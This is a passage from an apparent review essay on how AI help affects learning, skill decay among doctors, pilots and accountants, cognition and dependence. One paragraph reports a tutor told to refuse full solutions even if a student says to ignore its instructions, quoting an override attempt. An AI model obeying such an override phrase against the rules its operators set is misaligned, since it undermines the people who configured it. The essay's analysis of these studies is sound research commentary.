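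The assistant sometimes stopped working, and these unplanned outages let the researchers see how agents performed without it. Agents who had been using the assistant kept their gains while it was down. This suggests that they had learned something from its advice, perhaps how to calm an angry customer or which question to ask first. The outages were a rougher test than an exam, because agents may have saved useful replies to paste in later. But they tested people in real jobs who had used the tool for their ordinary work and not as a lesson.

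Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, tested the same possibility with random assignment. In one experiment, 2,238 adults took a short lesson on five principles of good professional writing, such as using fewer words and making text easy to read. Some then practised by rewriting a poor cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles at once. Others practised without it, and the rest did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a different letter without AI.

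The people who practised with AI typed about a quarter as much during practice as those who practised alone, but they wrote better letters in the test, by 0.38 standard deviations. The advantage was just as large a day later. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, about 65% predicted that people would learn more by practising alone than with AI.

In another experiment, people who practised with AI scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than people who had received personal feedback from professional editors. One experiment included a group who looked at a letter that the AI had rewritten, but could not edit it and typed nothing. They improved as much as the people who had practised with the tool, so the benefit seems to have come from seeing a good example.

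These results are strong evidence about a narrow skill. An AI model assigned the main score, which measured how well a letter followed the same five principles that the tool used to rewrite letters. The difference was smaller when human judges compared pairs of letters. They preferred letters by people who had practised with AI in 54% of comparisons, and letters by people who had practised alone in 50%. The judges rated the AI group and the editors' group equally.

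A day later, the people who practised alone wrote no better than people who had not practised. AI help therefore looked good compared with practice that didn't work, even though the writers saw one AI-written suggestion for improvement after practising. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* has a similar comparison. In that experiment, with 274 people, help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17% in mathematics, compared with 1.85% for a group that had no help.

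Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) make a more modest claim in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, that a little AI help does no harm and may do some good. They gave 132 adults logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order from a set of clues. Participants worked alone for 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes when two of the three groups could use AI help, and then alone again. The "AI" was a simple program that revealed the correct positions of either one or three objects. Each use reduced the score for a solved puzzle by a fifth of a point.

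The researchers matched each group of people who used the help with people who had performed similarly at the start but used none. Heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, were later much slower than their matches and placed an average of 4.15 objects correctly, compared with 4.99. Light users placed 4.95, compared with 4.61 for their matches.

The light users' advantage is weak evidence. If light use made no difference, a gap at least that large would still turn up by chance about 8% of the time. Matching people on their early scores also can't rule out that light users were more patient or curious. In the groups that the researchers assigned at random, people offered the larger hint ended up about level with people who had no help. People offered the smaller hint ended up somewhat worse, though that result is about as uncertain as the light users' advantage. The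 larger hint also widened the gap between strong and weak performers, apparently because the weaker ones asked for help sooner and more often.

### Why the results differ

Effort can't be the whole explanation, though it is the obvious one. Students who copied answers stopped working and learned less, and programmers who handed over their coding stopped thinking about Trio. But people who only looked at a rewritten cover letter made almost no effort and learned more than people who practised.

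A better explanation is that the outcome depends on whether the AI's answer shows what the person is trying to learn. Nearly everything that makes a cover letter good is visible on the page, so a reader can copy its brevity or layout the next time she writes one. The same is true of a tactful reply to a customer. But the answer to an equation doesn't show how to solve it, and the position of one object in a puzzle shows little about how to work out the rest. Lira and colleagues suggest this as a reason their results may not hold for mathematics or programming.

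Code is somewhere in between. A programmer can read a finished program and see which Trio functions it uses, but not the mistakes someone else would have made while writing it. This fits the quiz results, in which AI users were furthest behind on debugging and least behind on reading code.

AI help also tends to look worse the more effective the practice it is compared with. The Turkish students without AI had just seen a teacher solve similar problems and had notes to consult, so their practice was probably useful, and students with the plain chatbot missed some of it. A student who has no teacher, no textbook and no idea where to start could gain from the same chatbot.

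People's aims also differ. The adults in the writing experiments had signed up for a lesson and a test, and over 90% said they were at least somewhat motivated to improve their writing. A teenager with nine subjects may just want to finish her homework. The chatbot makes it easy to do that without learning anything, and doing so raises her marks.

This explanation fits the experiments, but nobody has tested it by giving the same people help with both kinds of skill. A meta-analysis of university studies, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant evidence that the effect of AI depended on the subject, the type of task, or how long students used it. That is a reason not to treat the explanation as settled, although categories such as "science" may be too broad to reveal the difference, since a science course includes both lab reports and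 equations.

### Tutors that withhold answers

Many designers of educational software have concluded that a tutor should not give answers. Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons, advertises that its AI tutor, Khanmigo, helps students solve problems "without giving you direct answers". The tutor in the Turkish experiment had similar instructions. It had to ask students to show their work before it helped them, reveal as little as possible at first, and refuse to give the full solution even if a student told it to ignore its instructions. If a student got the answer right without guidance, it had to ask her to explain how.

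The evidence for such tutors is mixed. In the Turkish experiment, the tutor avoided the harm the plain chatbot caused, but students learned no more with it than with a textbook. Strömberg and colleagues cite an experiment led by Greg Kestin, in which Harvard students learned more physics in less time with a specially designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class. But *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in which a tutor that coached students produced only small gains, no greater than ordinary practice software did. A short lesson with motivated students at a selective university is a favourable setting, so the longer trial may be a better guide to what most schools can expect.

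Students also have to be willing to use the tutor. In Turkey, the researchers supplied laptops that opened directly to the assigned chatbot, and staff watched for anyone who tried to visit another site. At home, a student who gets a hint when she wanted an answer can open a different chatbot. Strömberg and colleagues report that free or cheap tutoring tools were often available in China, but most students preferred general chatbots that gave quick answers. The researchers suggest giving more weight to closed-book exams, so that students have a reason to want the tutor.

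Withholding answers can also be the wrong design. A writing tutor that only asked questions about a cover letter would deprive the student of an example, which seems to be what taught people most. Withholding only the part of the task the student is trying to learn would be more sensible. A student who can do algebra but not physics could set up the equation herself and let the tutor solve it.

The same rule would suit the stroke patient doing a writing exercise from her speech therapist. If the exercise is meant to help her find words, a chatbot that supplies them straight away removes the useful part. One that shows her the word only after she has tried might help. None of these studies tested patients, so this is a guess.

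### Skills that trainees never acquire

Medical educators use the term "never-skilling" for the risk that trainees who rely on AI from the start will fail to develop an ability, as opposed to losing one they already have. Shen and Tamkin cite a 2024 paper in which Brooke Macnamara and others warn that doctors who train with AI might not develop the keen eye they need to recognise certain conditions.

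The experiments with students and programmers make this worry plausible, but they don't show that it is happening in hospitals. Much may depend on when a trainee sees the software's answer. If the software marks small tumours on a scan before she looks, she never has to search for them, which resembles copying from the plain chatbot. If she searches first and then sees the marks, she gets immediate feedback on every scan, which few human teachers have time to give, and she might learn faster than doctors did before AI.

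Never-skilling would be hard to detect. An experienced doctor who gets worse can be compared with their own earlier record. A trainee has no such record, so the only useful comparison is with similar trainees who learned without AI, who are becoming harder to find. By June 2025, only about one in five students in the Chinese county had never used generative AI.

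## Losing a skill one already has

People who say that AI will harm our abilities may mean any of three things. A beginner may never acquire a skill, which is the danger for students who copy a chatbot's answers. Someone who already has the skill may lose it through lack of practice, which psychologists call skill decay. Or a basic cognitive ability, such as working memory or attention, may decline and weaken all the skills that draw on it. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, a retired surgeon who can no longer tie a particular knot has lost a skill, but that doesn't show that her memory is failing.

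In a survey of US health-care workers reported in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Macnamara and others (2024) warned that people could lose skills this way without noticing. The loss would be easy to miss because a doctor's results can stay good as long as the AI is working. She has to be tested without it to find out what she can still do alone.

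### Colonoscopy in Poland

Four Polish clinics did switch it off, on some days, as part of a larger trial. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes the ones she finds. Hospitals judge her work by a simple measure:

Adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma ÷ all colonoscopies

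A higher rate goes with better protection against bowel cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared roughly the three months before the clinics it studied introduced AI, in late 2021, with the three months after. The software marked possible growths on the doctor's screen. It came on automatically on randomly chosen dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

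| Period | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, days without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, days with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

On days without AI, the detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), so doctors detected adenomas in one fewer patient out of every 17. The rate fell at all four clinics, and only four doctors improved. Doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods, but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a change.

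Budzyń and colleagues concentrate on the first two rows of the table. The last row shows that even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before the software arrived. Across days with and without AI, the rate after its introduction was 24.0%. The drop on days with AI could be chance. If it wasn't, either the software didn't make up for what the doctors had lost, or something else was lowering the rate on all days.

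### Other explanations for the fall

To measure a carry-over effect, the Polish researchers would have needed comparable doctors who went without AI throughout. They had none, so they used the same doctors' earlier results instead. Choosing the AI days at random does not solve this problem, because it makes them comparable with the other days in the same months but not with the months before.

The patients may have changed. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. Suppose, to take invented shares, that older patients made up 55% of the total in the first period and 45% in the second:

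Before = 0.55 × 35.6 + 0.45 × 14.8 = 26.2%

After = 0.45 × 35.6 + 0.55 × 14.8 = 24.2%

The rate would fall by 2 points even if the doctors were as good as before. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. The second period also had more men, which should have raised the rate. But researchers can only adjust for what the clinics recorded, and 37% of the patients had no recorded reason for the examination. Poland had also suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, during the study. The clinics used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, and those people may have differed from earlier patients in unrecorded ways.

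In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points to workload as a possible factor. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have been tired or hurried. The rise probably overstates the extra work, because some of these examinations replaced screening. The time each doctor spent looking while withdrawing the camera would be a better measure of haste, but the researchers did not have that information.

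Luck may also explain some of the fall. The rate at the clinic that started highest, at 39.7%, fell by 12 percentage points, while the rates at those that started at around 22% fell much less. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the top clinic may just have had a lucky three months. Luck explains less well why rates fell at all four clinics.

Another possible explanation is that the doctors made less effort. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues give a similar explanation, that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. A doctor who has learned to wait for a mark on the screen may search less thoroughly when no marks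 appear, though she could still find the adenoma if she looked properly. Missing it is just as bad for the patient, but a reminder might correct a changed habit, whereas a decayed skill needs practice.

In one of several letters the journal printed in reply, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that some of the change was "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting less and give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish data do not show that the doctors got better at anything else. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried about sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are hard to see and that the Polish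 detection rate did not count. The Polish researchers replied that any loss might indeed be larger for these, and described their study as "hypothesis-generating".

### Later colonoscopy studies

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also took part in a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

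| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9% to 39.5% was statistically significant. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but their patients in the last phase were older, and the gain almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for such differences.

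Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains why the Norwegian and Polish results differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit better than a decayed skill.

The trial is not a strong test of whether relying on AI harms experienced doctors' skills, though, because AI did not help the six in the trial, and so they may not have been relying on it. Their results are also compatible with a lasting fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial did not count growths smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline in detecting only those.

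A Japanese study makes the timing explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) followed doctors for three years at one hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Like the Polish doctors, they alternated between working with and without AI, but their detection rate without it did not fall, and those who had been good at finding adenomas improved.

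Three years is long enough for doctors to improve through experience, which could hide a loss of skill. The researchers also did not assign patients randomly. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number examined without it, but doctors found 16 invasive cancers in the group with AI and 31 in the group without it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues attribute this difference mostly to unmeasured differences between the patients. They may well be right, but that would mean the matching did not make the groups alike, and the same differences could have affected the detection rates.

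One study found a worrying fall and two did not, but none is decisive. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. For experienced doctors, a temporary drop in unassisted performance seems plausible, but a permanent loss of skill remains unproven. Budzyń and colleagues ask for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order.

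### A gain with AI and a loss without it

The strongest evidence that AI helps doctors find disease comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their scans. In the standard method, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*).

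Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers found at screening or in the following two years, compared with 73.8% for the standard method. False alarms were equally common, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Between screenings, 82 cancers surfaced with AI and 93 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

By the detection rates Sánchez quotes, AI-supported screening found about 75 more cancers at the first look, but only 11 fewer turned up over the next two years. Some of the other extra cancers may have been slow ones that would have surfaced after that, and a few might never have done any harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. But it used random assignment, which the Polish study lacked, and it shows that radiologists with AI can find more cancer with less work.

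The Swedish and Polish results are compatible because they measure different things. The Swedish figures compare assisted performance with ordinary practice, while the Polish ones compare doctors' unassisted performance before and after they got used to AI. The Swedish trial didn't test how well the radiologists performed once the software was taken away. They read far fewer scans when they had the software, so they also got less practice, and whether that affected their skill is unknown.

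A hospital may need both numbers. Suppose its doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they have AI, in 36% with it, and in 22% when it is unavailable after they have got used to it. If AI is available for a share *a* of patients, then:

Average detection rate = 36*a* + 22(1 − *a*)

The average rate equals the old 28% when the software works for about 43% of patients. A hospital where it works for 99% of patients would average 35.9%, far better than before. But the rate would be only 22% for patients who came on a day when the software failed, and for patients of a doctor who had moved to a hospital without AI.

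The invented gain of 8 points is close to the average gain of 8.1 in 20 randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that such trials overstate the benefit of the software. If doctors search less well on their days without AI because they use it on other days, the comparison group is worse than ordinary practice. In Poland, the detection rate with AI was 2.9 points higher than on days without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before the clinics had AI. The same doubt would apply to the Swedish trial if radiologists who had got used to AI also read the scans in the standard group.

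### Pilots and accountants

Researchers were studying skill decay in pilots long before people worried about chatbots. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of which steps they had done, and working out where the aircraft was.

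Airline pilots fly regularly, but the autopilot and the flight computer do much of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and removed the automation piece by piece. All of them had learned to fly without it. Most still switched off the autopilot occasionally for practice, but none practised navigating by radio beacons without the computer.

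The pilots mostly handled the aircraft well. The main exception was breaking off a landing and climbing away, which leaves little time to think. In one of the two hand-flown versions of this exercise, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds, compared with two of 32 in the other.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking than with flying by hand. Without the flight computer, some lost track of where they were or what to do next, and some failed to recognise broken instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings. Pilots who missed an assigned altitude while flying by hand were typically off by less than 1,000 feet. When they also had to navigate without the computer, they missed five of 32 altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet.

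The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their minds wandered from the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew with the least help. How much pilots' minds wandered under automation was related to how well they did on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep these skills if they follow what the computer is doing.

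Because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, they could not observe decline. The 1971 experiment is better evidence of decay, and both studies found the same kinds of skills to be fragile. Hand-flying needs practice too, though. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Still, the pattern is worrying for users of AI, which mostly takes over remembering, planning and diagnosis, the kinds of skills that pilots lost first.

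Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied accountants at a Finnish IT company who found out what they had forgotten when the company changed its software. For more than a decade, a specialised program had kept track of the company's fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. Accountants spread the cost of these assets over several years. A machine that costs €10,000 and lasts five years might count as an expense of €2,000 a year, but the sums get harder when a company sells assets early or the tax rules treat them differently. The program did all these calculations automatically. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that did not, so the accountants had to do them in spreadsheets.

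Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, including staff of the firm that made the old program. The accountants had to relearn complicated procedures they had once known, and thought they were likely to make mistakes. The researchers call such deskilling "latent" because, as happened here, nobody notices it until the automation stops.

This case study relies on people's memories, and nobody tested the accountants before or after. Only two of the accounting staff who brought up the old program worked directly on fixed assets, and both resented losing it, which may have affected what they said. But the accountants had gone ten years without using the skill, so a loss is much easier to believe here than in the colonoscopy studies, where it is doubtful after only three months.

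Losing a skill may not be a bad thing. Accountants no longer add long columns of figures by hand, and no one wants them to. Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that workers have to let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation, and that the trouble starts when they remain accountable for work they no longer understand. An accountant can be legally responsible for a tax report even if a program prepared it.

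### Basic cognitive abilities

None of this suggests that the pilots or accountants became less intelligent. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), including Macnamara, expect AI to erode the skills that people hand over to it completely. They think basic cognitive abilities may be safer, mainly because these are so hard to change. Psychologists have spent years trying to improve working memory and attention with training exercises, but people who get better at the exercises hardly improve at other tasks. Where training does help, people seem to use their existing capacity more efficiently rather than gain more. Handing over a few tasks may therefore not lower an ability much, since even months of deliberate effort don't raise it much.

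The argument is plausible, but something that is hard to raise may be easier to lower. A training programme adds a few hours of mental exercise to a life already full of it. Heavy use of AI could remove mental exercise from most of a person's working day for decades, and no training study tests that. However, most people who hand over one task still think about others, so the losses may well be confined to the skills they stop using.

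In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab asked 54 people from Boston-area universities to write short essays in three sessions. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the rest had no tools. The researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp and used it to estimate connectivity, which is how strongly activity in different parts of the brain is linked. Connectivity was highest in people who wrote without tools and lowest in those who used ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote anything from the essay they had just produced.

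If ChatGPT was doing part of the task, one would expect lower connectivity during it. Leg muscles are less active in a lift than on the stairs, but that doesn't mean a person taking the lift can no longer climb. High connectivity isn't always a sign of better thinking either, since a practised person may need less effort for the same result. People's inability to quote the text is more worrying, but it shows that they hadn't learned a text they had hardly written, not that their memory was failing.

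Only a fourth session could show whether any effect outlasted use of the tool. Eighteen people returned for it and swapped conditions, so nine who had been using ChatGPT now wrote without it. Their brain connectivity was weaker than that of people who had practised writing unaided, and Kosmyna and colleagues warned of an accumulating "cognitive debt". The education researchers Vitomir Kovanović and Rebecca Marrone objected that the comparison was unfair because the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time, while the others had already done so three times and knew what to expect. With nine people in the group, one or two unusual participants could also have changed the result. To show a lasting decline in a basic ability, researchers would have to test memory or attention before and after months of AI use, and compare the results with those of similar people who had not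 used AI.

Cash and colleagues allow for exceptions. Schooling seems to modestly change basic cognitive abilities, and years of handing work to AI might also affect them, particularly in early childhood. If schooling does this by making children think hard, a child who has AI do the thinking might miss part of the benefit. As with trainees who never acquire a skill, comparing her with her own earlier results would not reveal the loss.

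## Reliance and dependence

People who worry about dependence on AI may mean that users need it, that using it has left them less able to manage alone, or that they find it hard to stop. Needing a tool is usually harmless, but becoming less able or being unable to stop is harmful.

### Three meanings of dependence

A short-sighted man relies on spectacles because he can't read distant road signs without them. But wearing them hasn't made his unaided eyesight any worse, and he can go without them for a weekend if he doesn't mind the blur.

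Satellite navigation can leave a driver worse off when the signal fails than if she had never had the device. After following its directions around her city for ten years, she may not know streets she probably would have learned by finding her own way. She is dependent in the sense that she functions worse without the device, even though she could switch it off tomorrow without a struggle. A person can also be dependent in the sense of finding it hard to stop, as when someone keeps opening a chatbot after resolving not to, though he is as capable as ever.

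Difficulty in stopping, the last of these senses, counts against a drug or tool only if using it created the difficulty. A person with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin, so she has to inject it for life and would die without it. If difficulty in stopping just meant that stopping has bad results, she would be about as dependent as anyone can be. But stopping is dangerous because of her disease, which the injections did not cause.

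| Example | Needs it for something she could not do alone | Worse without it than if she had never used it | Hard to stop because she has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacles | Yes | No | No |
| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | Yes | No | No |
| Satellite navigation | Sometimes | Probably, if she would have learned the way | Rarely |
| Stimulants in a healthy person | Rarely | Possibly, for a time | Sometimes |
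| Chatbot | Sometimes | Yes, in some experiments | Some users say so |

Relying on something can still do harm if the supply fails, mostly because of the plans people have made around it. A short-sighted man who breaks his spectacles at home is no worse off than if he had never owned them, but if he has taken a job as a driver, he can't work. A spare pair in the car removes nearly all of that risk. A person with diabetes likewise has good reason to fear a shortage of insulin but no reason to wish she had never started taking it.

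Needing a therapy for life doesn't count against it. An antibiotic may cure an infection in a week while insulin never cures diabetes, because the diseases differ. If lifelong need were a fault, the best treatment for an incurable condition would look worse than a useless one that the patient soon gave up. A stroke patient who will always need a chatbot to write to her landlord is in a similar position to someone who needs insulin, as long as using the chatbot hasn't prevented a recovery she could have made.

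Her supply is less secure, though, because a company can change or withdraw a chatbot at short notice. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, an article on AI in mental health, warns that users may be unprepared for this. It suggests that distress after losing a chatbot suddenly may be an expected response, and partly a consumer protection issue.

### Tolerance, withdrawal and misuse of stimulants

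Healthy people who take stimulants to think better are a natural comparison for people who use AI, but most research on tolerance and withdrawal concerns patients. In *Addictive Potential of Methylphenidate*, Bieś, Chabrzyk and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies and found that some patients with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) become tolerant, meaning they need a larger dose for the same effect. In one study, a year of treatment increased the availability of the transporters that clear dopamine, which may be how the brain adapts to the drug.

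Tolerance to stimulants seems to depend on the dose. *Tolerance to Stimulant Medication for Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* describes the records of 166 patients on methylphenidate, 41 of whom became tolerant. All 41 were among the 68 patients who needed more than 60 mg a day, and in many cases the tolerance disappeared after about a month. A student who takes 20 mg before an occasional exam gets far less of the drug than those patients did. *A review on modafinil* reports little tolerance in studies of patients with depression or narcolepsy, although some long-term users may need higher doses.

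Withdrawal from methylphenidate is usually mild. In a double-blind study that Bieś and colleagues describe, children with ADHD had no physical withdrawal symptoms when they stopped taking it, but their ADHD symptoms quickly returned. Stopping was unpleasant because of their underlying condition, as it is with insulin. Rare exceptions include an adult who had been taking very high doses and developed muscle spasms on the second day of detoxification.

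Bieś and colleagues report that misuse of the drug is more common in people without ADHD, who more often take it to concentrate than to get high. Patients whose doctors monitor their treatment have a low risk of addiction. The risk rises with large doses, and with snorting or injecting, which get the drug to the brain faster.

I.M. Matters (2025), a publication for doctors, summarises US survey data from 2021 and 2022 on adults aged 18 to 64. Of those who used prescription stimulants, 25.3% misused them and 9.0% had a use disorder, meaning their use caused significant impairment or distress. These figures combine people with and without a diagnosis, so they don't give the risk for a healthy student.

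A diagnosis doesn't always reliably separate patients from healthy people seeking enhancement. Bieś and colleagues cite research in which a substantial proportion of students seeking an ADHD diagnosis did not make a credible effort on the tests, which lowered their scores. Some healthy people may therefore get the drug as therapy and use it as enhancement. Good long-term studies of adults are scarce, and Sahakian and colleagues note that some newer "smart drugs" sold online have no published clinical trials.

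Caffeine is a familiar example of a drug that can leave people worse off when they stop taking it. Regular coffee drinkers may get headaches and feel sluggish without it, so a cup may only bring them back to normal. In a hypothetical example, a woman would react to a signal in 400 milliseconds if she had never drunk coffee. As a regular drinker, she takes 420 milliseconds after a night without it and 400 after a cup.

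Apparent gain = 420 − 400 = 20 milliseconds

Gain over never having drunk coffee = 400 − 400 = 0

*The Caffeinated Brain Part 1*, a review of 63 studies of caffeine and brain activity, calls withdrawal the most prominent risk of bias in the research. Most studies made regular users abstain for 10 to 24 hours before testing, and only six directly examined whether caffeine was just relieving withdrawal. But withdrawal symptoms do not always come with worse thinking. In *Effects of Caffeine and Acute Aerobic Exercise on Working Memory*, regular users reported more symptoms after 12 hours without caffeine, yet their working memory was as fast and accurate as before. An earlier study had found otherwise.

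A company could mistake dependence on an AI tool for a benefit of the tool if it took the tool away from regular users for a day and measured how much less work they did. To tell the two apart, it would need a comparison group that had never had the tool.

### Three experiments on losing an AI assistant

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with such a comparison group. They recruited 1,222 paid participants online in the United States and randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant. Then they took the assistant away and gave everyone the same three problems. The earlier experiment with Turkish students had found that people can do worse after AI help. Liu and colleagues added a "skip" button to see whether people also gave up.

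In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems that became steadily harder. A typical problem in the middle of the range was:

(2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5 = 11/12 × 3/5 = 11/20

The AI group had an assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5, in a panel beside the problems. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems, although the instructions had mentioned that it would not always be available. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and the researchers told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty. They therefore took skipping a problem as a sign that the participant had chosen not to try.

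The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance test. Participants answered five of these with or without AI and then three alone. The table shows results for the last three problems in each experiment, with † marking statistically significant differences.

| Experiment | Recruited | Included in the analysis | Solved: AI group | Solved: comparison group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: comparison group |
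|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 354 | 307 | 57% | 73%† | 20% | 11%† |
| Fractions, second | 667 | 585 | 71% | 77%† | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 201 | 168 | 76% | 89%† | 8% | 1%† |

The carry-over effects were −16, −6 and −13 percentage points. Skipped problems counted as unsolved, but skipping can account for only about half of each gap. The AI group also made more errors on the problems they attempted, perhaps because the comparison group had just had more practice.

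The largest gap is the least trustworthy, because of a selection problem that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In the first experiment, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to make sure the rest could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 41 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only six of the 191 in the AI group.

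An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that AI has no effect, and that a quarter of the people in each group are weak at fractions. The weak ones solve 15% of the final problems and the others solve 75%. If the rule removes every weak person from the comparison group and none from the AI group, then:

Comparison group = 75%

AI group = (0.75 × 75) + (0.25 × 15) = 60%

The gap would be 15 points, nearly as large as the one in the experiment, even though AI had done nothing.

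To avoid this in the second experiment, the researchers gave everyone three easy fraction problems before the assistant appeared and excluded people who solved none. This removed 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the comparison group. The comparison group also had a side panel with worked solutions to those problems, which disappeared when the AI group lost the assistant. The gap in solved problems shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, which suggests that selection had caused much of the first result. A 6-point difference over three problems means about one fewer solved problem for every five or six people.

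This smaller effect is more believable. It remained among people who had solved all three easy problems, with a solve rate of 78% in the AI group and 85% in the comparison group. The difference in skipping was no longer significant in this subset, so the evidence that AI makes people give up on fractions is weak. The evidence is better for reading, where the researchers also screened participants beforehand, but that experiment was much smaller and its screening test was a single question.

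After the second experiment, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group, and skipped 5%. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the assistant, solved 89%.

People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the results don't show that asking for answers caused the harm. Those who ignored the assistant scored 12 points higher than the comparison group, who had no assistant, so they were probably keener or better at fractions to begin with. People who asked for answers may likewise have cared less about the task from the start. Liu and colleagues point out that the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems, but three easy problems could have missed such differences.

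Liu and colleagues propose two mechanisms for the loss of persistence. First, AI may change people's sense of how long a task should take. After a few answers that arrive in seconds, two minutes of working with fractions feels long, so people become more inclined to ask for help, which makes working alone feel harder still. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do, so they have less reason to keep trying when they get stuck.

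Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. People may also have been annoyed at losing a helper that did the work for them, especially when their pay was the same whatever they did. The comparison group lost a panel too, but theirs only repeated solutions they had already seen.

The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would last an hour. It might fade quickly, or it might build up over months of daily use, as Liu and colleagues fear. The experiments show that people can function worse after using AI than if they had never had it, at least for a few minutes. They do not show that anyone found it hard to stop using AI, since the researchers took it away.

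### People who feel dependent

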